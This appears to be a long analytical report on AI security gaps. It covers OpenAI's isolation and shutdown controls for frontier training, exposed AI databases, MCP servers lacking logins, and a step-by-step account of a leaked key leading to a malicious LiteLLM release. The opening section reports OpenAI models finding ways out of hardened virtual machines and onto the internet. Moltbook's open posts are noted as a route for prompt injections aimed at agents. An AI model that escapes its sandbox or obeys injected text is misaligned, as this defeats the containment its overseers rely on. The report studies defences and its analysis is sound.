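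OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. Later that month, it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model can do, a virtual machine separates the work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI uses its own strongest models to look for weaknesses, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. This is a good reason to have more than one barrier and to test them before relying on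 them.

OpenAI also built a central system, called Control Room, that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it can stop a model even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program. If Control Room is unavailable, frontier models in research stop producing output. This is the "fail-secure" behaviour that Lampson and colleagues wanted, but it means that a fault in Control Room can halt research.

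The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. OpenAI therefore stops the work automatically in the most urgent case, when a model reaches the internet.

These barriers apply only while a model is in the research stage. Before public release, OpenAI employees start using the model for real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI tests the model's behaviour before employees start using it and monitors all use, but no longer relies mainly on isolation.

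### The price of strict security

OpenAI says its new requirements caused "great cost and delays" in frontier research. It estimates that monitoring a model's use adds about 20% to the computing cost of that use. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, though neither stopped all research. In August, a significant amount of work still had to be moved to the new environments, and OpenAI's largest planned training run of its kind was on hold.

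Anthropic, by contrast, considered its safeguards solid enough that month to make a slowdown unnecessary and cited a 186-page risk report in support, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

A developer that counts only its own losses will buy too little security if a theft of its model weights would also harm other people. Suppose, for illustration, that strict security costs a developer $200 million a year in money and lost time, and that a theft would cost it $5 billion. The security pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least four percentage points. If the theft would also do $20 billion of harm to other people, a reduction of at least 0.8 points is enough to make the security worthwhile for society.

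Competition adds to the problem. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% yearly chance of losing its weights.

| Who adopts strict security | Yearly chance that at least one model is stolen |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 27% |
| One developer, which cuts its own risk to 1% | 20% |
| All three, each cutting its risk to 1% | 3% |

A developer that acts alone bears the full burden but removes less than a third of the danger. Anthropic's argument about collective action is right to that extent. But it is a better reason not to pause alone than to leave weights less secure, because a developer that pauses alone can lose its lead to competitors, while securing its weights protects that lead from anyone who would steal them.

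A requirement that applied to every developer would remove most of the competitive penalty. RAND researchers studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, and concluded that written requirements also need inspection and enforcement. Anthropic's policy calls for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for their safety and whether that case is good enough.

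## Deploying AI before securing it

A company can build a parental-leave chatbot in an afternoon. The chatbot needs a model, the leave documents and a credential to read them. It works just as well without an inventory of what it can reach, limits on its access, logs or a shutdown plan. Nothing forces the company to add these safeguards before launch, so they often come later, when the chatbot has more users, more data and wider permissions.

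Security controls are harder to add once other programs depend on the system. Suppose a company chatbot's document search accepts requests from any program on the company's network without a login. Three months later, the human-resources dashboard and the onboarding tool both depend on it. If the engineers now require a login, both programs will stop working until their owners change them, and without logs the engineers may not know who the owners are. The easiest solution is to exempt the existing programs, but then the search still accepts requests without a login.

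Something similar happened with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace its history in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. The first version, in November 2024, didn't require a login because MCP began as a tool for programs on one machine. A March 2025 revision made the standard login for remote servers OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account. Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that OAuth is still optional in the protocol.

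A further revision in November 2025 introduced a preferred way for programs to register with a server. For compatibility, it kept an older method that lets programs register themselves automatically. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that accepted the older method and found flaws in how 96.6% of them handled it.

### A simple model of exposure

Let λ be the average number of successful attacks a year on a system that lacks its protections. If attacks are equally likely at any time and λ is 0.5, the chance of a compromise on any one day is about 0.5/365, or 0.14%. The system gets through an unsecured period only if it gets through every day of it. Multiplying the daily chances of survival over *T* years gives approximately e<sup>−λT</sup>, so the chance of at least one compromise is

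$$1-e^{-\lambda T}.$$

If λ is 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is about 12% over three months, 22% over six months and 39% over a year.

The amount of data at risk also grows. Suppose the system collects a million records a year, and the first intruder copies everything collected so far and leaves. The expected loss is about 53,000 records if the system is unsecured for six months and 14,000 if it is unsecured for three. Halving the period cuts the expected loss by nearly three-quarters, because a compromise is less likely and there is less to take.

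In practice, λ changes over time. It can jump when someone publishes a flaw, as the attack on LiteLLM soon after its advisory suggests, and it also rises when a product becomes famous. To account for these changes, replace λT in the formula with the rate added up over the whole period. A system with a rate of 20 a year during one week in the news has a 32% chance of compromise that week, which is higher than the chance over six quiet months at a rate of 0.5 a year.

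### DeepSeek and Moltbook

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous within days for models that rivalled the leading American ones. Researchers at Wiz began to examine its systems soon afterwards, according to *DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History* (Crouse, 2025). They listed about 30 of the company's internet addresses and checked them for unusual open ports. Wiz says they found an open database "within minutes".

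The database required no login and gave visitors full control. It held over a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, and Wiz announced the discovery on 29 January, after DeepSeek had closed the database. The data therefore covered about three weeks, though the database may have been open for a longer or shorter time. CPO Magazine reported no clear sign of abuse but considered it very possible that someone else had found the database before Wiz, because standard scanning was enough to find it.

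Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026, according to AI CERTS's *Wiz Reveals Moltbook Database Security Breach, 1.5M Keys Exposed*. Its founder said publicly that AI had written all the code. The site kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database that web pages contact directly, using a key that any visitor can see. This is safe if the developer sets up *row-level security*, rules that determine which records each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook had not done so.

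Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone with the visible key could access 1.5 million tokens for controlling agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. Some of those messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts, so the fault at Moltbook also put its users' OpenAI accounts at risk. Visitors could also edit any post, which means an attacker could have planted prompt injections in posts that thousands of agents read.

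Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook made its first fix 83 minutes later, closing three tables. Wiz then found other open tables and could still change a live post after the second fix. Moltbook made the fourth and last fix at 01:00 on 1 February, just under three hours after the report. If the database had been open since launch, it was exposed for three to four days.

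Wiz doesn't report any criminal use. But another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same fault, so at least two people discovered it within days of the launch. An attacker would have needed no more skill than they did.

Open storage was still causing leaks in October 2026. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million exposed files belonging to 302.ai, a service that offers access to many AI models. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher total. Nobody confirmed any malicious access in this case either.

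The lack of confirmed harm is only mildly reassuring. Someone can copy an open database without breaking anything, and a company that hasn't set up a login may not keep good records of who has accessed the data.

### Measuring the gap directly

Famous cases can't show how common the problem is, because researchers look hardest at famous companies. Crissy Field, a German security firm, instead looked for one fault across many applications. According to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), the firm searched a public web archive and found 159,041 projects built with Lovable, a service that writes an app from a description. Of these, 34,545 used Supabase, as Moltbook did.

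The pages of 24,664 projects, or 71% of those using Supabase, sent database records to a visitor who hadn't logged in. Some of these records may be meant to be public, such as a shop's product list, so a better indicator of security failures is the 7,403 projects (21%) whose records included email addresses. Some of those addresses may be public contact details, but Crissy Field's examples include a forum with over 80,000 exposed profiles and more than 200,000 chat messages.

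Estimates of how many MCP servers lack a login depend on what researchers count as a login. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live servers on the internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools, 29% required a fixed key and 30% used OAuth. Padilla audited 414 servers in July 2026 and reports that 91.8% lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%, which includes both the servers open to anyone and those that required a fixed key.

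Padilla also found that 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later, and took this as a sign that developers deploy quickly without a security review. Many of the servers could equally have been short experiments. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers, most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could read over 5,000 records.

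*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a more alarming figure from Mysterium VPN, which found a web-level login on only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI services. A scan for exposed services will naturally find few protected ones, and the company sells a product for private connections.

These measurements show that thousands of live AI services lack basic protection, but not what share of all AI deployments do, because a scan from outside can't count services their owners have properly hidden.

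### Surveys of adoption and readiness

Surveys can cover those hidden deployments, but they record what people believe or are willing to admit. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) draws on 804 respondents from 92 countries, according to AB magazine. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports the answers of 536 IT and security professionals surveyed by the SANS Institute, a training company.

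| Survey | Adoption | Readiness | Who gains from concern about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | 90% believe employees use AI | 12% have a documented, regularly tested way to shut AI systems down | ISACA sells credentials in AI audit, security and risk |
| World Economic Forum | 77% use AI for cybersecurity | 64% have a process for assessing AI tools' security before deployment, up from 37% | Its partner Accenture sells security consulting |
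| Bromiley | 78% use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% | 36% have a formal AI risk programme, up from 35% | SANS sells courses, and the sponsor sells AI security software |

ISACA's 90% includes uses as minor as drafting emails with a chatbot, and an organisation that does nothing riskier with AI hardly needs a shutdown drill. The 78-point gap between that figure and ISACA's 12% is therefore not the share of organisations that are unprepared. It is more worrying that 56% of ISACA's respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system during a security incident. That time is part of *T* in the exposure model. But some of those respondents work in audit or privacy, and a colleague might have known.

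The World Economic Forum's survey result is the best evidence that organisations are catching up. Respondents were asked specifically whether they had an assessment process in place before deployment, and the share answering yes rose by 27 percentage points in a year, to 64%. Most of these said they repeat the assessment periodically, but 24% of all respondents do it only once.

SANS found almost no progress on formal programmes. The rise from 35% to 36% is well within the sampling error of about four points either way for 536 people. Both results could be right, because a company can assess each tool without a programme to manage it afterwards. Bromiley reports that 69% of organisations now assess outside suppliers' AI risks, up from 57%, but 47% trust suppliers to manage those risks without an audit, up from 27%. Some of the assessments may therefore be only a form that the supplier fills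 in.

The SANS survey also found that 63% of practitioners can't see well enough where their organisation uses AI models and what those models expose, up from 56%. *The 2026 SANS AI Survey*, a page by the survey's sponsor, Backslash Security, opens with this figure and then locates the problem on employees' computers, which the company says existing security products were never built to inspect. The sponsor's interest is a reason to give more weight to the scans, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

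### Tools that nobody approved

An inventory can't include tools that the security team doesn't know about. *Shadow AI* is employees' use of AI without their organisation's approval. Even among the security teams in the SANS survey, 39% said their organisation used generative AI for security work informally, with no policy. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* similarly found that 79% of the centres that watch for attacks use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

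AI app builders have made shadow AI riskier, because employees can now publish whole applications as well as paste text into chatbots. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the Israeli security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with four such services, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Axios checked several of the exposed apps itself. PPC Land, citing WIRED's report of the same research, says the 5,000 were apps with essentially no security controls, and that close to 2,000 of them exposed private data. On either account the share is around 1% or less, but one app held summaries of conversations between doctors and patients.

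The services disputed the findings. Replit's chief executive said public apps are expected to be accessible, and Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public. Lovable and Base44 also complained that Red Access hadn't supplied the addresses they needed to investigate.

They have a point about apps that are meant to be public, but some of the services made new apps public unless the user changed a setting. An employee who forgets to change a private default will soon hear from a colleague who can't open the app. With a public default, everyone can open the app, including the colleague, so the employee may never find out that it is public.

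### Why organisations launch early

The World Economic Forum says the market's drive to adopt new AI features often outpaces security. Managers also feel pressure to justify money already spent, and only 22% of ISACA's respondents said the return on AI had met or exceeded their expectations. Launching a new feature quickly can help managers justify that spending in a way that adding a login screen can't.

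Much of the cost of a security failure falls on people outside the company that deploys the system. Suppose a company can launch a feature now or spend three months securing it first. The feature earns $100,000 a month, so waiting costs $300,000. A compromise would cost the company $500,000 and its users $3 million. With λ at 0.5, the chance of a compromise during three unsecured months is about 12%, so the expected loss is about $59,000 for the company and $353,000 for its users. The company does better by launching now, even though the combined expected loss of about $411,000 exceeds the $300,000 cost of waiting.

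Often nobody is responsible for making that comparison. The employee who builds an app may not know that it needs securing, the security team may not know that it exists, and the hosting provider leaves the settings to the user. Outsiders can also have trouble finding someone to warn. More than 210,000 of the exposed AI services in the 2025 scan by Hou and colleagues had no valid domain name, which is usually the first clue to the owner.

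### The case for launching early

The calculation above leaves out what users gain. If three months' use of the feature is worth more than about $111,000 to them, launching now is better overall. For a medical or safety tool, earlier use could be worth far more.

Some AI tools also prevent attacks. Organisations in the World Economic Forum's survey use AI mainly to detect phishing (52%), to spot and respond to intrusions (46%) and to analyse users' behaviour (40%). Suppose a company faces 0.5 successful attacks a year, and a new detection tool would prevent 0.2 of them but add 0.1 through its own weaknesses. If the company waits six months to secure the tool, the chance of a successful attack in that period stays at 22%. Deploying it at once lowers the chance to 18%, but if the tool's weaknesses added 0.3 attacks a year instead, deploying it would raise the chance to 26%. Few companies can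 estimate well how many attacks a tool would prevent or add. About two-thirds of the practitioners in the SANS survey also said that an AI security tool had misled their team in the past year.

Another argument for early use is that testing can't reveal every fault. The share of SANS respondents reporting significant shortcomings in AI threat detection and response rose from 45% to 63% in a year. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor, thinks this happened because teams were finally running AI at a scale where its faults showed, not because AI got worse. If he's right, another six months of laboratory testing might not have found those faults. Also, if an organization bans AI until it is fully secure, employees who want it may use it secretly.

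This is a good argument for accepting faults that only real use can reveal, but it doesn't excuse leaving a database without a login. Wiz found the faults at DeepSeek and Moltbook within minutes, using methods the companies could have used themselves before launch.

### Checks, limits and stages

A short pre-launch check can catch faults like these. Someone outside the company's network lists every address and port that responds, then tries to read and change each table without logging in. Someone else logs in as an ordinary employee and asks the chatbot for a salary letter. The testers also shut the system down and time how long that takes. The check has to start from a full list of tables and services, because Moltbook's first fix missed some of the open tables. It also has to be repeated when the system changes, because a new table may lack the access rules set on the older ones.

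People who build an app for themselves are unlikely to run such a check. Red Access's chief executive, Dor Zvi, doesn't think it is feasible to teach the whole world about security. Wiz suggests that AI coding assistants could switch on row-level security by default, and that hosting services could scan for exposed keys and unsafe settings. The few services that host most of the apps could make these changes, which would protect people who have never heard of these problems.

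Limiting permissions can lower the risk without much delay. Suppose the most sensitive data used by the $300,000 feature accounts for 80% of the possible harm but only 10% of the benefit. If the company launches without that data, three months of use are still worth $270,000, and the expected loss falls from $411,000 to about $82,000. The company can connect that data once it has set up the access rules and logs.

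A *staged release* starts with a few users and adds more as the system performs well. Its value comes from what the developer learns before adding the rest. Starting with a tenth of the users cuts the benefit and the harm by roughly the same proportion, so it doesn't by itself make an unsafe launch worthwhile. To learn from the early stages, someone has to watch the logs, and the developer has to decide in advance what would stop the next stage. In the SANS survey, 52% of respondents recommended testing models rigorously across different scenarios before full deployment, and since most of their deployments were still at an early stage, many of them had time to do so.

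The limit also has to apply to attackers. The exposed customer database that Zhou and colleagues found was meant for a company's own staff, but the server accepted requests from anyone. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview had a similar gap, and an unauthorised group got in through the contractor's access. If a company invites only a hundred employees to try a chatbot but leaves its database open to the internet, fewer people can report problems while anyone online can still cause them.

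## Written policies and working controls

The company behind the parental-leave chatbot may already have a policy against open databases and unapproved tools. A *policy* is a written statement of what an organisation requires. It has no effect until it is enforced by a *control*, which is a technical or human measure that prevents, detects or limits a specific harm. For example, an attacker who finds a working key on the internet can use it even if the policy required someone to cancel it months ago.

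### From a rule to evidence

The rule "exposed keys must be revoked" requires the system that issued an exposed key to stop accepting it. Deleting the file that contained the key isn't enough, because anyone who copied the key can still log in.

The rule sets no deadline and doesn't name anyone who has to do the revoking. To enforce it, a company needs four more things:

1. A *standard* fills in the details. For example, a key counts as exposed once it has appeared anywhere outside the company's password store, and the engineer on call must revoke it within an hour, even if this interrupts a service.
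2. A control does the work. A scanner searches every code change for keys, and a program revokes each one it finds or wakes the engineer on call.
3. A *test* checks that the control works. Somebody tries the old key and confirms that the system rejects it. Once a month, the security team also publishes a harmless decoy key and times how long it stays valid.
4. *Evidence* is a record of the test, such as the system's own dated log of the rejected login, kept where the people responsible for the key can't edit it.

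A ticket marked "done" is much weaker evidence that an exposed key was revoked than a rejected login with that key, because the ticket records only what somebody believed or intended. NIST's guide to assessing its security controls, SP 800-53A, describes three methods: examining documents, interviewing people and testing the control. An assessor who skips the testing can conclude that a company revokes its exposed keys while one of them still works.

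### Four ways a rule fails

Sometimes there is no control at all. The company publishes the rule on its intranet and relies on engineers to remember it.

More often, a control covers only some cases. For instance, GitHub by default blocks attempts to publish many recognisable kinds of key in a public repository. But a password that a company made up for its own internal tool may not match any pattern GitHub looks for.

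A third failure is an exception that stays open. For example, an engineer gets permission to keep an old key for a weekend because a payroll program depends on it, but nobody sets an end date. The last failure is an untested control, such as a revocation program that stopped working after an update and has reported no errors since.

Small gaps at each step add up. Suppose a company exposes 20 keys a year. Its scanner finds 90% of them, and staff open tickets to revoke 95% of those and complete 95% of the tickets. About 16 keys get revoked and nearly four keep working. If the security team tests every key with a ticket, finished or not, it catches about one of the four. If it tests every key the scanner found, it also catches the one that never got a ticket. Only a better scanner or an automatic expiry date will address the two that the scanner missed.

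### Accepted risk and unmanaged risk

An organisation can respond to a risk by reducing it, avoiding it, transferring it (for instance, to an insurer) or accepting it. An *unmanaged risk* is one for which nobody has knowingly chosen any of these responses.

In the payroll example, a manager might learn that revoking the key would stop wages from going out on Friday, agree to leave it active until Monday, and have somebody watch every login until then. The company could still lose data that weekend, but the manager knows about the risk and has set an end date. If the key is still active in March because everyone forgot about it, nobody is managing the risk any more, even though the key and the policy are the same.

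An accepted risk can still be large, and the person who accepts it may not be the one who would suffer, as when a company accepts a risk to its users' data. But accepting a risk gives it an owner, whom others can ask to reconsider. If the risk is instead recorded as solved, nobody is responsible for it, and people may build other things on the assumption that it is gone.

### How one key led to a malicious release

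In October 2026, LiteLLM, an AI gateway that attackers had already compromised in March, published malware through its release pipeline. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), by the company's director of security and one of its engineers, traces the attack to a key that staff had marked for revocation five months earlier.

On 27 May, somebody committed a configuration file to one of LiteLLM's public repositories. It contained the master key to an internal installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents that propose changes to code. Staff quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys that needed revoking. Jensen and Wang report that staff did not revoke the master key, but don't explain why.

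The agents needed access to GitHub to submit their proposals. LiteLLM had given the platform an unrestricted token that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation. GitHub normally asks people to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but that check doesn't apply to this kind of token.

On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that at about 22:11 UTC that day, the attacker added code to temporary branches of two internal repositories. The code ran in LiteLLM's automated systems and sent out two engineers' tokens. Minutes later, the attacker deleted the records of those runs.

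Eleven days later, the attacker tried to change the repository that controls releases so that it would fetch LiteLLM's code from a lookalike account, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". That repository had strict approval rules, and the attacker couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

Normally, an engineer starts a LiteLLM release and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it could release fixes more often. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start a release and the other to approve it.

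| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the repository's rules and redirects the pipeline |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The malicious container images appear |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the pipeline's runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
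| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks it |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the container images |

The package was available for about an hour and three-quarters, and the container images for just over two and a half hours. The images stayed up longer because the attack began before dawn in California, and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the container registry.

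Like one of the March versions, the malware ran whenever Python started. LiteLLM found that customers on its private enterprise release were not affected.

### What is known about the damage

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package. As with the March downloads, this is not a count of victims.

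There is good evidence that at least some theft succeeded. Martin reported that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz said this fitted the pattern of criminals who run AI models at other people's expense. Jensen and Wang found that the attacker mainly targeted AI provider keys inside LiteLLM's systems, which fits the same pattern.

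By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. That is weak evidence that few were harmed, since a company may not know it was breached or may not want to say so. The attacker had not been identified. Police in Australia have charged two men accused of belonging to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but Martin reports no link between the group and the October attack.

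LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed version 1.107.0 on a connected machine to assume their credentials were stolen and to replace every credential the machine could reach. Given how the attack began, it was also important for users to check that the old credentials no longer worked.

### Where the chain could have been broken

Most of the steps depended on a weakness that a known control addresses.

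| Step | Control that would have broken the chain | Limit of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes the master key | A scanner that blocks the commit | It has to recognise the company's own type of key |
| Staff list the key but don't revoke it | A test that the old key no longer works | It has to cover every key on the list |
| The key works for 136 days | Automatic expiry after 90 days | It leaves the key usable until late August |
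| The agent platform holds the owner's token | A separate account that can only propose changes | An intruder can still propose harmful changes |
| Code on a temporary branch reads engineers' tokens | Tokens available only to approved branches | An owner can change this setting |
| The owner's token switches off the release rules | An automatic freeze on releases after any such change | The freeze has to run outside the owner's control |
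| Two stolen tokens start and approve a release | Approval from the device in the office | The same |
| Users install the new version at once | A waiting period of a day or more | It also delays urgent fixes |

Testing the old key was the easiest control on this list, since it takes seconds and would have revealed a failed revocation on 27 May. The limited account for the agents would have been the most valuable, because it would have reduced the damage from any intrusion into the platform, including one that used no leaked key.

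LiteLLM had relaxed its release rule days before the attack, but Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs. The office device would have protected the release only if nobody could remove it from the process through GitHub, for example because the package registry required a signature from the device.

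One token could override or delete the repository's rules, the approval step and the run records. This undermines the claim in LiteLLM's first account of the incident that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". A fourth control under the same token would have added little protection, and the same is true of adding another check to a compromised host that already runs all the others.

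An alert would also have been worth having, because the attacker changed the repository's rules between 32 and 92 minutes before the malicious package came out. But an automatic freeze is the better control here, because it was between about three and four in the morning in California and somebody would have had to wake up, understand the alert and act on it.

### Why the repairs after March didn't help

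LiteLLM was attacked in March and had a new release pipeline by the end of the month. Dholakia and Jaffer say it has isolated environments, stronger security gates and a safer separation of releases. The company also hired Veria Labs to audit its gateway and, according to Dholakia and Jaffer, started paying outside researchers for reports of flaws. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia (2026) promised new certification under two security standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

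These measures mostly addressed the March attackers' way in, a compromised scanner that could read a publishing password. LiteLLM listed the new pipeline's principles as limiting what each package can access, keeping fewer secrets in the environment, avoiding compromised packages and preventing tampering with releases. In October, the attacker used an owner's token to give the pipeline new instructions, and it built and signed the malware as it would any other release.

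The weak point was also in a different system. LiteLLM announced a public preview of an agent platform on its blog on 8 May, more than five weeks after announcing the new pipeline. Auditors of the gateway's code had no particular reason to examine an experimental internal tool. But once that tool held a token that could be used to rewrite the release process, it became part of the trusted computing base of every LiteLLM release.

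Part of the hardening worked. The strict approvals on the release repository stopped the attacker's first, quieter attempt and forced a more conspicuous one. If a person or a tool had been watching for that kind of change, the March hardening might have saved the release.

The certification is harder to judge. SOC 2 is a standard under which independent accountants report on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period of months. On 8 September, LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced that an independent auditor had validated the company's controls. By then, the master key had been public for 104 days and still worked.

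The announcement doesn't specify which systems or months the auditor examined, so it doesn't establish that the auditor missed the key. But the example shows that a customer can infer little from the existence of such a report, because auditors usually test only a sample of cases. If a company had 400 revocation tickets and one was incomplete, an auditor who picked 25 at random would have a 6% chance of seeing it. If the key never had a ticket, the chance would be zero. A program that tried all 400 keys every night would find the working one within a day.

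### LiteLLM's repairs since October

As soon as LiteLLM suspected that GitHub accounts were compromised, it removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was confident the attacker hadn't reached. It locked its public registries. It then began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had seen.

Revoking every token took more work but was sensible. The attack began because staff had identified the right key and then failed to revoke it, and working from a list of tokens "probably" affected would have risked the same mistake. Revoking everything also makes checking simpler, because any old token that still works is an error.

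LiteLLM replaced the key that signs its container images on 23 October. In mid-November it stopped using a stored key and began signing with short-lived credentials, so a thief can no longer copy the signing key and use it later. That change would not have prevented the October release, because the pipeline signed whatever it built and the attacker did not need to copy a key.

On 2 November, LiteLLM changed how often it releases new versions and began a trial of a version with long-term support, according to its list of announcements. This may be a useful security measure, since LiteLLM had relaxed the approval rule to release more often.

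The best test of these changes would be a controlled exercise in which someone outside the company tries to publish a package using an owner's stolen token. If the attempt succeeds, LiteLLM still has the weakness that mattered most in October.

### How common is the gap?

IANS, an American cybersecurity research and advisory firm, reported in August 2026 that 66% of organisations had a stand-alone AI policy, while 19% had defences against prompt injection. Between 47% and 66% of organisations therefore had a policy but no such defences, depending on how many of those with defences also had a policy.

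Neither figure measures the share of organisations in danger. Prompt injection defences are only one kind of control, and a company whose chatbot reads no outside content and can't take actions has less need of them. The 19% may also overstate how many organisations are well protected, because a respondent might count a sentence in the chatbot's standing instructions as a defence, and no known defence stops prompt injection completely.

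IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025 studied 600 organisations that had suffered breaches and found that about 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Of those with a policy, 34% regularly checked for unapproved AI tools, a common problem. So only about one in eight of the organisations had both a policy and regular checks.

The report's most quoted figure is that 97% of organisations with a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper access controls for AI. Organisations with such a breach were 13% of the total, or roughly 78. More importantly, the figure doesn't show how many organisations *without* an AI breach also lacked the controls. If that share were also 97%, organisations lacking the controls would be no more likely to have an AI breach than those with them. Lacking them probably does increase the risk, for the reasons the LiteLLM case makes plain,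 but this figure doesn't prove it. IBM also sells products for governing and securing AI.

Survey respondents often cannot know whether a control works. On 28 May, a LiteLLM employee could honestly have answered in a survey that the company identified and revoked exposed keys.

Measuring controls directly is better than relying on written policies. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that were open to the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login at all. Rules against default passwords are among the oldest in computer security, so many of the gateways' owners presumably have one. The scan establishes that outsiders could get in, but not whether the owners had no rule or didn't enforce the one they had.

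Government auditors can demand access and aren't selling a product. In *Government cyber resilience* (2025), Britain's National Audit Office reported on independent assessments of 58 critical government IT systems, which departments had previously assessed themselves. The independent assessments found significant gaps. Several basic controls were at a low level of maturity, including keeping track of equipment and software, monitoring for attacks, and planning a response. The government's written strategy from 2022 had aimed to harden its critical functions significantly by 2025. The audit covered IT in general, so it provides little direct evidence about AI systems, though they depend on the same controls.

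US agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport, had to assess how AI might endanger their sectors. The US Government Accountability Office (2024), in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, found that the agencies had submitted the required assessments but that none had fully evaluated the level of risk, because none had measured both how bad an event would be and how likely it was. Without both measurements, the agencies couldn't properly use the assessments to match their countermeasures to the risks.

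### What standards and laws require

The main outside standards for AI security differ greatly in legal force and in whether they require paperwork or proof that controls work, so they may not force a company to close these gaps.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft published in December 2025, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile lists outcomes that organisations should aim for and helps them decide which matter most. It is voluntary, and organisations choose their own evidence that they have met the outcomes.

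NIST's control overlays are more specific. They select and adapt controls from the agency's catalogue, SP 800-53, for particular uses of AI, such as a chatbot or a single agent. The catalogue already covers exposed keys through control IA-5, which calls for establishing *and implementing* procedures for handling compromised credentials and for revoking credentials. Federal agencies have to apply the catalogue to their systems, and its companion guide explains how assessors should test the controls. For private companies, all of this is voluntary unless a contract requires it.

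Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, which run from design to the disposal of old models and data. The European standards body ETSI used it as the basis for a technical specification in 2025 and then for a European Standard, EN 304 223. Both use "shall" for their firmest requirements, but these bind only organisations that choose to follow them or have agreed to by contract. They include both documents and actions. For example, developers are to keep records of their models and data, and to test systems in a security assessment before release.

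The supply-chain guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate issued with agencies from seven other countries has no legal force either. Its recommendations about file formats and checksums are concrete enough for an engineer to check whether a company follows them, but nobody inspects companies for compliance.

The EU's AI Act, the only law in this group, imposes two main cybersecurity duties. Article 15 requires *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to resist attempts to alter their behaviour or exploit their weaknesses, including by poisoning data or models. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

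The second duty began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for many systems.

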